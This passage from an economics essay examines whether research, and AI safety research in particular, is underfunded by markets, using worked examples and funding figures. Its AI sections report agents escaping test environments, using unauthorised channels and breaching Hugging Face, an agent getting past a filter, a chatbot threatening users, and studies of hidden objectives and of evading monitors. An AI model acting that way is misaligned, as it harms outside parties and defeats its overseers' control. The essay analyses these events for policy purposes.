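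Priority also creates problems. Two teams may race to the same result and waste much of their effort. A team may also refuse to share the data behind a published paper because it might help a rival. Writing documentation for a database earns little credit, so David expects scientists to do too little of it. A funder can make data sharing a condition of a grant, but it has to check that researchers comply.

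### Measured returns to research

The theory predicts that research is worth more to society than to whoever pays for it. In 2013 Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen tested this on American companies. One company's spending on research and development (R&D) can help others by giving them ideas, or hurt them by taking their customers. To separate these effects, the economists measured how similar companies were in the technologies they used and the markets where they sold.

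*Have R&D spillovers changed?* extends their data by 15 years, to 2015, and finds that the social return on an extra dollar of R&D rose from about three times the private return to about four times. At the later ratio, if a company earns 10 cents a year on its last dollar of R&D, society as a whole, including the company, earns about 40 cents. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, found that knowledge spillovers were as large as in the mid-1980s.

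This is good evidence that companies do not capture all the benefits of their research. It is much weaker evidence about the benefits of an additional university grant, because the companies chose these projects expecting to profit from them. Even for companies, the ratio does not show how much extra research a subsidy would produce, because some of the money would go to projects they had already planned.

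Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers avoid comparing companies by starting from economic growth as a whole. Suppose a country spends a share $x$ of its annual income on R&D, and this makes income grow by $g$ a year. If it skipped R&D for a year, it would save $x$ but its income would be lower by $g$ in every later year. At a discount rate of $r$, that permanent loss is worth $g/r$, so the benefit per pound of R&D is

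$$\frac{g}{r\,x}.$$

In round numbers, growth of 1.5 per cent, a discount rate of 5 per cent and R&D spending of 3 per cent of income would give £10 of benefit for every pound spent on R&D. If R&D caused only half of the growth, the figure would be £5. Both figures are averages over all research, public and private, so the next grant could be worth far less if the best projects already have funding.

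Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens study public funding more directly. They track American productivity after changes in federal R&D budgets that were not responses to the state of the economy, and find that non-defence R&D spending raises productivity in the long run. Their estimate covers large programmes over several decades, so an official cannot use it to decide whether to fund a particular laboratory.

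Economists can assess health research differently because they can put a value on the treatments that result. *The impact generated by publicly and charity-funded research in the United Kingdom*, a review of earlier studies, reports an estimate that selected cancer treatments produced net benefits of £124 billion between 1991 and 2010, based on the value of the years of healthy life gained. The researchers credited 17 per cent of this to British research done about 15 years earlier, and calculated a return on that research of 10 per cent a year.

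Such a figure is sensitive to both assumptions. A pound that produces £4 of benefit after 15 years has earned about 9.7 per cent a year. If the benefit takes 25 years to arrive, the return falls to 5.7 per cent. If it takes 15 years but British research accounts for only half of it, the return is 4.7 per cent.

In a study included in the same review, Jon Sussex and colleagues found that each extra pound of public spending on medical research was associated with £0.83 to £1.07 of additional private R&D, 44 per cent of it within a year. This suggests that public research attracts private money instead of crowding it out, although a promising field could also attract both kinds of funding. The implied economic return was 15 to 18 per cent a year, not counting gains in health.

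Researchers can evaluate a grant programme directly by following the winners' careers. Toivanen warns that this may miss the programme's main effect, which could be to make many scientists work harder in the hope of winning. He also criticises funding bodies for being slow to adopt cheap practices that would make systematic evaluation possible. For example, a funder that chose at random among equally good proposals could learn what the money added for the winners, but not how much work the competition inspired among the losers.

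The main evidence against public funding comes from *The Case against Public Science*, by the British biochemist Terence Kealey. He cites a 2003 OECD report that compared growth in 21 countries between 1971 and 1998. On his account, privately funded R&D stimulated growth and publicly funded R&D did not, a result that surprised the OECD. He adds that Britain and the United States have grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1830, with no visible change when their governments began to spend heavily on science.

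Comparisons between countries are a poor test of the public goods argument, however. If Danish research helps German and Danish companies equally, it will not make Denmark grow faster than Germany, no matter how valuable it is. Much public R&D is meant to improve defence or health, which national income measures badly. The long record of steady growth is also ambiguous, because nobody knows what growth would have been without the public money. But Kealey's evidence does count against promises that a country will get richer than its neighbours by funding more basic science.

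### Tacit knowledge and contribution goods

Kealey's more fundamental objection is that copying is expensive. He cites Edwin Mansfield's study of 48 products that companies in New England copied during the 1970s. On average, copying cost 65 per cent as much as the original invention and took 70 per cent as long. Part of the reason is tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully write down. When the sociologist Harry Collins studied the spread of a new type of laser in 1971, he found nobody who had built one from written sources alone. All the successful teams had visited a laboratory that already had one.

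A copier must also employ researchers who can understand the work, and they stay competent by doing research themselves. Kealey puts the cost of this at the remaining 35 per cent, so that copiers pay 100 per cent in total and get nothing for free. The 65 per cent is a measurement, but the 35 per cent is only the amount needed to reach 100. A company's researchers can also use their training to copy many inventions, so only part of the cost of employing them should count towards each one.

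High copying costs weaken the case for free access. If the oven maker had to spend £2 million to understand the alloy data, free access would produce a net gain of £2 million instead of £4 million, which is still better than the patent. If copying cost 65 per cent of the original £7 million, the oven maker would not use the data, and free access would do no better than the patent. But Mansfield's figure probably exaggerates the cost of using a published finding, because the cost of copying a product includes the cost of building it. David replies that learning calculus may be expensive, but people who have learned it can keep using it without imposing costs on anyone else.

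Kealey and the economist Martin Ricketts turned the objection into a theory in 2014. They called science a "contribution good", whose benefits go mainly to people who contribute to it. Suppose each of ten companies can run a laboratory for £4 million a year. A company with a laboratory gains £1 million from the work of each of the other laboratories, while a company without one gains nothing because it can't understand the work. A company would lose £1 million by opening a laboratory if three others had one, but would gain £5 million if all nine others did.

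In this example nobody can free ride, but research may never start, because each company waits for enough others to join. The state might need to support the field until enough have joined, and could then withdraw. This resembles the island sea wall, where residents will build high if they trust their neighbours to do the same.

The theory explains some behaviour that Arrow's does not. Kealey cites a survey in which ten of eleven American steel companies regularly exchanged proprietary information with rivals, and estimates that about 7 per cent of industrial R&D goes to pure science. *National policies for technical change* (1996) reports that some large European and Japanese companies each publish 200 to 500 papers a year, as many as a medium-sized university. Publishing helps them join the networks in which scientists share what they know.

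But companies still underinvest in research under this theory. Once a company has a laboratory, it can understand its rivals' work without doing more research. If it runs one more project, it pays the whole cost, but the other nine companies also benefit. So do people who do no research, such as patients who take a drug without understanding the chemistry. A contribution good can therefore attract many contributors who each contribute too little.

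For the same reason, evidence that companies do some basic research does not show that they do enough. Private support can also disappear quickly. *Vanishing industries and the rising monopoly of universities in published research* describes how Bell Labs, an American industrial laboratory associated with eight Nobel prizes, cut its staff from 30,000 to 1,000 between 2001 and 2009 as it ended its basic research programme. Nelson had attributed earlier withdrawals by electronics companies to global competition. Dominant companies could tolerate leaks of their results because few competitors were able to use them.

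Tacit knowledge also supports a different argument for subsidies. *National policies for technical change* argues that the most useful product of basic research is trained people, not published information. A company that trains a researcher loses its investment when she moves to a competitor, so companies will train too few researchers. Open publication makes such moves easier because other employers can see how good her work is.

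### Political direction of research

If the state pays for research, politicians and officials influence what scientists study. Patrick Michaels, a climate scientist who directed a science centre at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, claimed in a reply to Kealey that this had biased his own field. He argued that scientists who depend on public money to study a problem have a reason to exaggerate it. To test this, he classified 115 articles from *Science* and *Nature* over 13 months in 2006 and 2007. He judged that 83 made climate change look worse than expected and 9 better, and left out the other 23. If the two results were equally likely, a split this uneven would be almost impossible.

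His test shows at most that the articles leaned in one direction. It does not show that funding was the cause, because he did not compare publicly funded work with any other kind. Earlier forecasts could have been too cautious, in which case honest new results would mostly be worse than predicted. Journals may also prefer alarming findings, whoever funds them. A better test would compare results on the same question from researchers with different funding sources.

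Private funders have biases too. In reply to Kealey, the medical historian Victoria Harden argued that drug companies prefer medicines patients take for years, such as statins, to vaccines needed only once or twice. She also described how American chemists tried to create a privately funded medical research institute after the First World War. Existing institutes opposed a competitor, the professions argued over who should run it, and industry was reluctant to pay for basic research. The supporters eventually turned to Congress, which created the National Institute of Health in 1930.

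Harden's strongest example is AIDS. Scientists first confirmed the existence of human retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, in 1979 and 1980, just before doctors recognised the disease in 1981. Much of that knowledge came from government research on cancer, and so did the screening programme that identified AZT, one of the first effective drugs. No official had planned for the cancer research to be used this way. Harden admits that private funders might have produced the same knowledge, but doubts that they would have done so as quickly.

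Nelson conceded that governments are usually clumsy at developing commercial products, and that Kealey was right to reject the simple model, popular since Vannevar Bush's 1945 report, in which science comes first and technology follows. But he pointed to agriculture and medicine, where private companies used knowledge from publicly funded research to make better products. The risk that politicians will direct research is a reason to spread decisions among several funders and let scientists judge proposals, though Michaels would answer that those scientists depend on the same money. That risk is a weaker reason to leave research to companies, which would choose different projects for their own reasons.

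### Free riding between countries

If scientific knowledge is available to everyone, a government might let other countries pay for it. The proposed US budget for 2027 would cut the National Science Foundation by about 55 per cent, to roughly $4 billion, and critics said this would help China take the lead. *If Science Is a Public Good, Let China Pay for It*, a Mises Wire article from an American free-market institute, replies that if science is a public good, Americans will benefit from Chinese discoveries anyway, and if it is not, the usual argument for subsidising it fails.

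The article is right that national prestige and market failure are separate reasons to fund science. But the second half of its dilemma does not account for research that has large spillovers without being a pure public good. The advice in the first half cannot work for every country at once, just as it could not work for all the river towns.

Toivanen answers that a country needs its own researchers to make use of foreign science. Economists call this ability absorptive capacity. If nobody in a country works at the frontier of quantum computing, nobody there can tell which new results matter or teach them to students. *National policies for technical change* makes a similar point about Japan, which other countries accused of living off their research. Japanese companies drew nearly all their R&D staff from Japanese universities, which had trained them at Japan's expense.

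Local benefits, such as trained scientists, can justify a country's spending on research more easily if the country is large. Suppose a project costs £100 million and produces findings worth £300 million to the whole world. A large country that receives a quarter of that benefit gains £75 million, so it would not pay for the project for the findings alone. It would if the work also trained scientists worth £30 million to the country. A small country that receives 2 per cent of the benefit gains only £6 million from the findings, and would need £94 million of local benefits to justify the same project. It might do better to pay for a few good research groups in each field its students need to learn, and to share the cost of larger projects with other countries.

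## Whether AI safety research is underprovided

In the claim that AI safety is a public good, "AI safety" can mean at least four things. Suppose a developer finds a way to tell when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, is trying to break out of the environment where engineers are testing it. Everyone whose computers the agent might have attacked is safer. The developer may publish the method or keep it secret, and its engineers may build it into a product. The lower risk, the published finding, the secret finding and the engineering are different kinds of good, and a market could supply plenty of one and too little of another.

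### Four goods under one name

Only the lower risk of large-scale harm is a public good without qualification. If an escaped agent is less likely to wipe a hospital's records, the hospital is safer whether or not it has ever paid an AI company, and its safety does not make the hospital next door any less safe. The scale of the harm matters because if a bookkeeping program can only lose money for the firm that bought it, that firm can pay for a more reliable one.

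A published finding is nonrival, and it is hard to stop anyone from reading it. Using it is harder than reading it, because a developer needs powerful computers and trained researchers, both of which are rival and excludable. A published method also has to be adopted before it can protect anyone.

A finding that a company keeps secret is still nonrival, but the company can exclude everyone else from it, which makes it a club good with one member. Rivals may have to pay to discover the same thing again. Yet when the company applies the finding to its own agents, it cannot exclude anyone from the resulting reduction in risk, so others, such as a hospital, benefit without ever seeing the finding.

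The engineering that makes one product safe is mostly a private good. An engineer who adapts a filter to one model cannot spend the same hour on another, and only customers get the more reliable product. The work still has a spillover, because it also makes the product less likely to harm people who never bought it.

| | Excludable? | Rival? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of large-scale harm | No | No | Public good |
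| Published findings | Hardly, though using them takes resources | No | Close to a public good |
| Findings kept inside a company | Yes | No | Club good |
| Engineering for one product | Yes, apart from its spillovers | Yes | Private good with spillovers |

### The claim and its assumptions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The project would bring together leading researchers and give them computing power, engineers and access to the most advanced models. The paper argues for it mainly on the grounds that researchers would work faster with more resources and better coordination. The public goods argument appears only in a footnote: "being a public good, AI safety may be underfunded by default". The paper does not argue for this claim or specify which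 kind of safety it means.

The project would publish its safety findings for everyone, but it could license other valuable inventions cheaply to member states. It would then be using a club good to attract support for a public good, much as a trade union can attract members with cheap insurance.

Ho and colleagues see two main obstacles, and neither is a lack of money. Safety researchers are scarce, and those who joined the project might leave the companies where they can best study the systems they want to make safe. Companies may also refuse to give researchers access to their models, because a visiting researcher could copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Some work, such as designing tests for dangerous abilities, needs only the interface that customers use. Work on a model's internal reasoning needs the weights, though an older, less sensitive model may be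 enough.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies and countries are tempted to free ride because a developer pays the whole cost of its safety measures, while people all over the world share the benefits. The paper distinguishes the core good, safety itself, from the tools that help provide it, such as technical standards and testing methods. Some of these tools are excludable or rival.

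They also show how easily people conflate the four goods. In 2024, a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice treated safety protocols and ways of verifying them as the public good. The Manhattan Declaration used the term for scientific understanding of AI, and the working report *AI Safety as Global Public Goods* used it for the capacity to govern AI. A United Nations advisory body added institutions and infrastructure for development.

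Among other things, the argument assumes that safety findings spread even when their owners try to restrict them. Blomquist and colleagues support this by pointing to the field's habit of publishing openly, but companies can abandon that habit when findings become valuable. The argument also assumes that developers and states will free ride if they can, although Blomquist and colleagues accept that a powerful state might gain enough from safety to pay for it alone, like the large city among the river towns. Rivalry between such states could undo the benefit.

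The authors write that calling AI safety a global public good would imply that safety knowledge should "be universally accessible". This demand for access belongs to the redistributive sense of "public good". They recognize that it could backfire, because companies that have to pay for safety research and then give away the results may do less of it. They give a reason to expect companies to fund too little safety research, but they present their work as a research agenda and do not estimate how much companies would fund or how much would be efficient.

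### When a company will pay

Suppose a £4 million research project would eliminate a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would cost £1 billion, which is an expected loss of £10 million. The developer would bear only £2 million of that expected loss, and other people would bear the rest. The developer will therefore not fund the project, and the world misses out on a net gain of £6 million.

Now suppose the same research also makes the developer's product worth £3 million more to the developer. The developer now gets £5 million in total from a project that costs £4 million, so the project will go ahead without help, even though most of the benefit still goes to other people.

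In general, let $L$ be the expected loss that a project removes, $s$ the share of it that the developer would bear, $v$ the project's value to the product and $c$ its cost. If nobody else gains from the better product, companies will neglect a worthwhile project when

$$sL + v < c < L + v.$$

A company may fund a great deal of safety research and still stop too early. Suppose a follow-up study costs another £4 million, reduces expected loss by a further £6 million and adds £1 million to the product's value. The total benefit is £7 million, but the developer still bears only a fifth of the loss, so it gains just £2.2 million and will do the original project without the follow-up.

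The number of developers also matters. If three developers would each bear £2 million of the original £10 million, they would gain by sharing the £4 million cost to save £6 million between them, but each may still wait for the others to pay. An industry fund could solve this problem without public money. It could not solve the problem when there is only one developer, because nearly everyone else who would gain is outside the industry.

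### What companies have chosen to study

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted papers on safe AI development published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large collection of preprints, kept papers that the companies had posted or whose first author worked for one of them, and put each paper in one category. They then considered how each kind of research could benefit a company through its reputation, its compliance with regulation and the usefulness of its products.

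In these categories, mechanistic interpretability means trying to translate a model's internal workings into concepts people can understand. A model organism is a system researchers deliberately build with a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, so they can study it. Control means limiting the damage an AI system can do even if it is working against its developer. Four of the categories accounted for 69 of the 80 papers.

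| Research | Papers | What a company stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | More helpful chatbots |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Insight for designing better models, and a way to attract staff |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Sales in high-stakes fields such as surgery |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence to show customers and regulators |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Little for now, and limits on power-seeking could make agents less useful |
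| Honesty | 3 | More dependable answers |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little while existing methods keep working |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Easier compliance with safety and privacy rules |
| Model organisms | 1 | Little, and the findings could invite regulation |
| Safety among several AI systems | 0 | Agents that work together better, though blame for failures is hard to assign |
| Control | 0 | The ability to deploy systems it cannot fully trust |

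Research on human feedback resembles the project in the example that adds £3 million to the product. Safety by design, which looks for new kinds of AI that researchers can prove are safe or whose safety they can explain, resembles the project that adds nothing. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting safety by design, model organisms and safety among several AI systems unless others paid for the work.

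Companies may also choose the easier work within a popular research category. They will probably prefer techniques they can use soon to speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments before a human judge. They also have a reason to develop evaluations that their own models will pass. Paying an outside tester solves only part of this problem, because the tester may want to be hired again. The number of papers on evaluation is therefore a poor measure of the supply of rigorous tests.

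Publication is also an imperfect measure of research. Companies may withhold work on robustness because publishing it would help attackers, and the search missed some relevant DeepMind research on interactions between AI systems, partly because the titles lacked the right keywords. Where the table shows zero, no paper met the criteria, but people at the companies may still have worked on the problem.

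Later publications fit some of the predictions better than others. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. The trained model was a model organism, a category of research that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect, though they allowed that Anthropic might be an exception. *SHADE-Arena* (2025), a control study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested whether AI agents could carry out a harmful side task without a monitoring system detecting it. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, on training models not to break rules covertly.

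A probable reason is that products changed. A company that sells agents has to worry about sabotage in a way that a company selling a simple chatbot does not, so research on it that once added nothing to the product now adds something. What companies neglect changes as AI becomes more capable, so a list of neglected topics from 2024 is a poor guide to what they neglect now. But a few papers on a topic do not show that companies fund enough of it.

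### Why private incentives might be enough

The best reason to expect companies to fund safety research is that customers want systems that do what they ask. An "alignment windfall" is work that makes advanced AI easier to align and also raises a company's profits, usually within a year. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers first developed it for safety, and that it then made chatbots much more helpful. An "alignment tax" is the extra cost or lost performance of building a system that is aligned as well as useful.

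Reputation also gives developers a reason to invest in safety. When Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, a persona called Sydney threatened users, and the company's reputation suffered. A developer with a good safety record may also find it easier to hire people who care about safety.

Liability makes a developer bear more of the harm it causes. If a court would make the developer in the example pay for the whole £10 million of expected loss, it would do the research even if its product did not improve. But liability can discourage research into whether a product is dangerous. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company whose own model organisms had revealed a danger might be more likely to lose a negligence case after an accident. A law that held companies liable for risks they knew about, but not for risks they never investigated, would lead them to do less of this research.

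The risks an AI company takes spill over onto other people even when its leaders share them. An executive who accepts a 1 per cent chance of death in return for a fortune imposes the same chance on billions of people who will not get the fortune. Some people doubt that AI companies have unusual incentives to be reckless, because a disaster large enough to threaten humanity would also kill the people who run them. They think the main problem is ignorance, since a developer that knew its system might kill everyone would not release it. This is a good reason to study how AI systems fail. Ignorance is also partly a public goods problem, because a company that pays to find out how dangerous a type of system is, and publishes the answer, informs all its rivals.

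### Harm that developers do not pay for

Liability is weakest for the largest disasters. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, an online post, imagines an AI company worth $800 billion and an accident that causes $5 trillion of damage. The company cannot lose more than it has, so it would bear at most 16 per cent of the loss. The post suggests that the real limit might be about $400 billion, or 8 per cent, because much of the company's value would disappear in the crisis. An accident ten times as large would give the company no extra reason to be careful. In the formula, $s$ falls as the disaster grows, so liability that works well for faulty bookkeeping software may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

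*Who Aligns the Alignment Researchers* argues that investors looking for a return will prefer to fund capabilities, because alignment earns a company money only to the extent that it makes its systems better at their tasks. This claim is too strong if it ignores reputation and liability, but it holds for research that protects only outsiders.

Competition can make matters worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. If the industry's total resources are fixed and more firms share them, the firms shift resources towards speed, which makes AGI more likely to cause a catastrophe once it is built. When the number of firms exceeds a certain threshold,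 they keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would cost each of two firms £30 billion, and would otherwise earn the winner £10 billion. The winner's expected loss is £10 billion and the loser's is £15 billion, so both would rather nobody built it. But a firm that expects its rival to carry on faces an expected loss of £15 billion if it drops out and £12.5 billion if it stays in with an even chance of winning. If it knew that its rival would stop, it would stop too.

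That is why the paper includes commitment devices, which let a firm bind itself in a way its rivals can trust, among the policies that could help. It also finds that a merger, limits on resources or a cautious public competitor can improve matters in some circumstances. In the model, for example, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer depends on how many firms there are. A model of this kind shows how competition could reduce spending on safety, but it doesn't measure how much competition has reduced it.

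Together, these arguments imply that research is likely to be underprovided when it mainly protects outsiders from rare, very large accidents and does little to improve the product. They give no reason to expect a shortage of research that makes next year's chatbot more reliable.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI said it was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models with reduced safeguards, and that an internal research model was mainly responsible. The agents communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

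OpenAI's response supports the view that companies have strong reasons to care about safety. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings and published a technical report. It also paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and delays like these are expensive for competing companies.

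Events before the breach suggest the opposite. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments. The breach then harmed a company that had no part in the tests. The first pause did not solve the problem either. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot, after which OpenAI announced a wider pause.

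OpenAI's incentives depended heavily on the breach being detected. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes how Hugging Face caught the intrusion and reported it to the police and the public on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models five days later. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed the breach, it might have harmed OpenAI much less. Companies can learn from accidents that someone notices and everyone survives, but this gives them little protection against an accident too large to recover from.

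The breach is weaker evidence that safety research is underprovided than that safety in general is. A company that ignores warnings may already have the knowledge it needs, and a new paper would not make it act. But explaining why the agents behaved as they did is a research problem, and outsiders cannot solve it alone. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks they would need: the ability to run all the models involved, complete records of what the agents did, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar incidents. Researchers might also need to remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changed. Every developer could use the explanation, but only OpenAI can give researchers the access they need to look for it.

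Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would neglect the safety of interactions between AI systems, partly because nobody would know whom to blame for a failure. But the agents in the breach all belonged to OpenAI, so the company had a strong reason to study how they had worked together. The prediction is more plausible for accidents involving agents from several companies.

### When safety research adds to risk

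Safety research does not always reduce risk, because many safety measures require advanced capabilities or help to create them. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". A better understanding of a model's internal workings, for example, could help engineers both detect deception and build more powerful models. If research succeeds in removing an expected loss of £10 million but speeds up a dangerous system that adds an expected loss of £12 million, the world is worse off.

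The overlap with capabilities research varies between kinds of safety research. According to the paper, companies can develop shutdown mechanisms, plans for responding to accidents and tools that detect harmful content without advancing capabilities much. Alignment research that depends on a deep understanding of advanced AI, and methods for supervising very capable systems, are described as much harder to separate from capabilities work. Companies are most willing to pay for safety research that also improves their products, so the research they have the strongest incentives to supply often carries the greatest risk of speeding up capabilities. The overlap also allows "safety-washing", in which a company describes an advance in capabilities as progress on safety.

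Safety research can also encourage developers to take more risks, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Economists call this risk compensation. Suppose a disaster would cost £100 million, of which the developer would bear £20 million. Releasing a system would earn the developer £1 million and be worth £2 million to its users.

| Chance of disaster | Developer's expected loss | Does it release the system? | Net gain to everyone |
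|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £2 million | No | None |
| 4% | £0.8 million | Yes | −£1 million |
| 2% | £0.4 million | Yes | £1 million |

If research cuts the risk from 10 to 4 per cent, the developer releases a system it would otherwise have withheld, and the world is worse off even though the system is safer. If research cuts the risk to 2 per cent, the release is worthwhile. But the developer might have released the system at 10 per cent anyway, perhaps because it feared losing customers to a rival. In that case, reducing the risk to 4 per cent would save £6 million. Safety research is therefore most clearly beneficial when developers are already determined to go ahead, but they are also most likely to neglect it in that situation.

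Some people who worry about catastrophe add that small, visible accidents are useful warnings. If research prevents these but not the largest accidents, companies and governments may see less reason to prepare. The Hugging Face breach shows that a visible accident can prompt action. But this is a weak reason to hold back research in general, because a warning helps only if people draw the right lesson from it, and the warnings OpenAI received before the breach were not enough to prevent it. The argument better supports favoring research that finds and explains failures over research that merely hides them.

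### When the least careful developer decides

Even useful research may do little if only the most careful companies adopt it. Suppose five developers each run a system that could cause a global disaster. Four of the systems each have a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, and the fifth has a 5 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 5.4 per cent. Halving the risk at the four careful developers reduces this to 5.2 per cent, while cutting the fifth developer's risk to 0.1 per cent instead reduces it to 0.5 per cent.

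Blomquist and colleagues apply Hirshleifer's three cases to different parts of AI safety. A breakthrough in proving that software is safe could come from a single team, so they suggest concentrating resources on the most important technical problems. Common standards need contributions from many developers. Basic safeguards resemble Hirshleifer's sea wall, where the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. They have to be in place wherever anyone develops or uses dangerous AI, because an accident in one country can harm people in all the others.

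The weakest-link case applies when a single system can do the damage and nobody else can prevent it. But if careful developers can use their own systems to repair security flaws before a careless developer's agents exploit them, their research protects people even if the careless developer never reads it. Ho and colleagues suggest using advanced AI for this kind of defence, although they warn that a system capable of this could be very dangerous in the wrong hands.

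Research can also help by making safety cheaper. If a safeguard costs the careless developer £3 million and saves it £2 million in expected losses, the developer will refuse it, however many papers recommend it. If researchers find a version that costs £1 million, the developer will adopt it voluntarily. If no such version exists, more research will not change the developer's decision, and someone has to make the developer bear more of the losses from an accident or stop it from running the system.

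## Whether underprovision justifies public money for safety research

Even if companies neglect some safety research, it doesn't follow that taxpayers should fund it. The money would have to pay for work that would not otherwise happen, go to good projects more often than bad ones, and reach people able to do the work. Other policies might work better, and several would make developers pay instead.

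### What the money adds

On its *Grants* page, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI systems, asks applicants to its Challenge Fund for research that "would not otherwise occur". Economists call this additionality. It is hard to check because applicants have a reason to claim it and nobody can observe what they would have done without the grant.

Suppose a government raises £10 million in tax for safety grants, which costs the economy £12 million because taxes discourage some useful activity. Suppose also that each pound spent on extra research produces £2 of value. If £6 million pays for new work and £4 million for work that developers would have funded anyway, the new work is worth £12 million and the developers save £4 million. The total benefit is £16 million, so the country gains £4 million. It would break even if only a fifth of the grant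 money paid for new work.

That calculation counts a pound saved by a developer's shareholders as equal to a pound taken from a taxpayer. Someone who ignores the shareholders' savings would conclude that the grants only just break even. The case for the grants also depends on what happens to the money they displace. A charity whose favourite project is already funded will probably pay for another safety project, so little is lost, but a developer may spend the savings on making its models more powerful.

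A funder can learn something about additionality by checking what happened to the applicants it turned down. The AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research backed by governments, companies and charities. The fund's first round received more than 800 applications, of which 101 were shortlisted and 60 were funded. The grants probably added little if most of the 41 unsuccessful finalists did the same research with money from elsewhere, and a lot if most of them dropped the idea. This comparison would be inexpensive but imperfect, because the winners had stronger proposals.

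The number of applications suggests that plenty of researchers want to do this work, but it doesn't show how many of them could do it well.

### What governments spend

The Alignment Project is unusual because it pools public and private money. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026), the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Canada's AI Safety Institute and its Australian counterpart also contribute, as do Anthropic, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders. The AI Security Institute sets the terms case by case, and a grant can combine cash, computing credits and help from expert researchers. Universities, start-ups and independent researchers can all apply.

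OpenAI's contribution could be evidence that public money attracts private money, but OpenAI might have spent the same money on safety research elsewhere.

In February the government promised a second round. By August the AI Security Institute had closed applications to *The Alignment Project* and said on the project's site that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Such gaps are a problem for a young field, because a researcher who leaves a secure job for a one-year grant needs some prospect of another grant.

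| Public programme | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million, partly private | £50,000 to £1 million for each of about 60 projects |
| AISI Challenge Fund | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 per project, for universities and non-profits |
| AISI, from the UK's October 2026 plan | £120 million | Testing AI systems, research and technical standards |
| AISI's US counterpart | About $10 million a year | The centre's whole allocation |

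The total for the Challenge Fund comes from Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The fund normally pays grant holders monthly, after they have done the work and reported on agreed milestones. This protects taxpayers but is easier for a university to manage than for a small non-profit with no savings.

The £120 million, from EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), covers much more than research grants and may cover more than one year. The US figure comes from WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (November 2026), which puts it at about an eighth of AISI's annual budget. That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year.

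Estimates of private spending are much less reliable. In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (2025), Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, put worldwide spending on alignment at less than $400 million a year. He started from Stephen McAleese's estimate that companies, universities and philanthropists together spend at most $176 million. To this he added $100 million for government institutes and a generous margin for error that makes up almost a third of the total.

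Fox's figure dates from March 2025, before the Alignment Project existed. It also depends on what counts as alignment research. If a company's work on making its chatbot follow instructions counts, private spending could be several times higher. The share of safety research that governments now pay for is therefore uncertain.

Fox wants governments to create a Global Alignment Fund. He calculates that if the 11 countries that had set up or promised AI safety institutes gave it 1 per cent of their public research budgets, world spending on alignment would rise almost tenfold. Their combined GDP is about $60 trillion. If they spend an average of 3 per cent of GDP on research and governments pay for a fifth of that research, 1 per cent of the public share is $3.6 billion a year. This shows that these countries could afford the fund, but not that $3.6 billion is the right amount.

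### Making developers pay

When grants come from general taxation, taxpayers cover a cost that developers might reasonably have been asked to pay. The alternatives to these grants differ in who pays and who chooses the research.

| Instrument | Who pays first | Who chooses the research | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants from general taxation | Taxpayers | A public funder | Developers may save money they would have spent |
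| Liability | A developer, after an accident | The developer | Damage can exceed the developer's assets |
| Compulsory insurance | Developers, through premiums | Developers and the insurer | Damage can exceed the policy limit |
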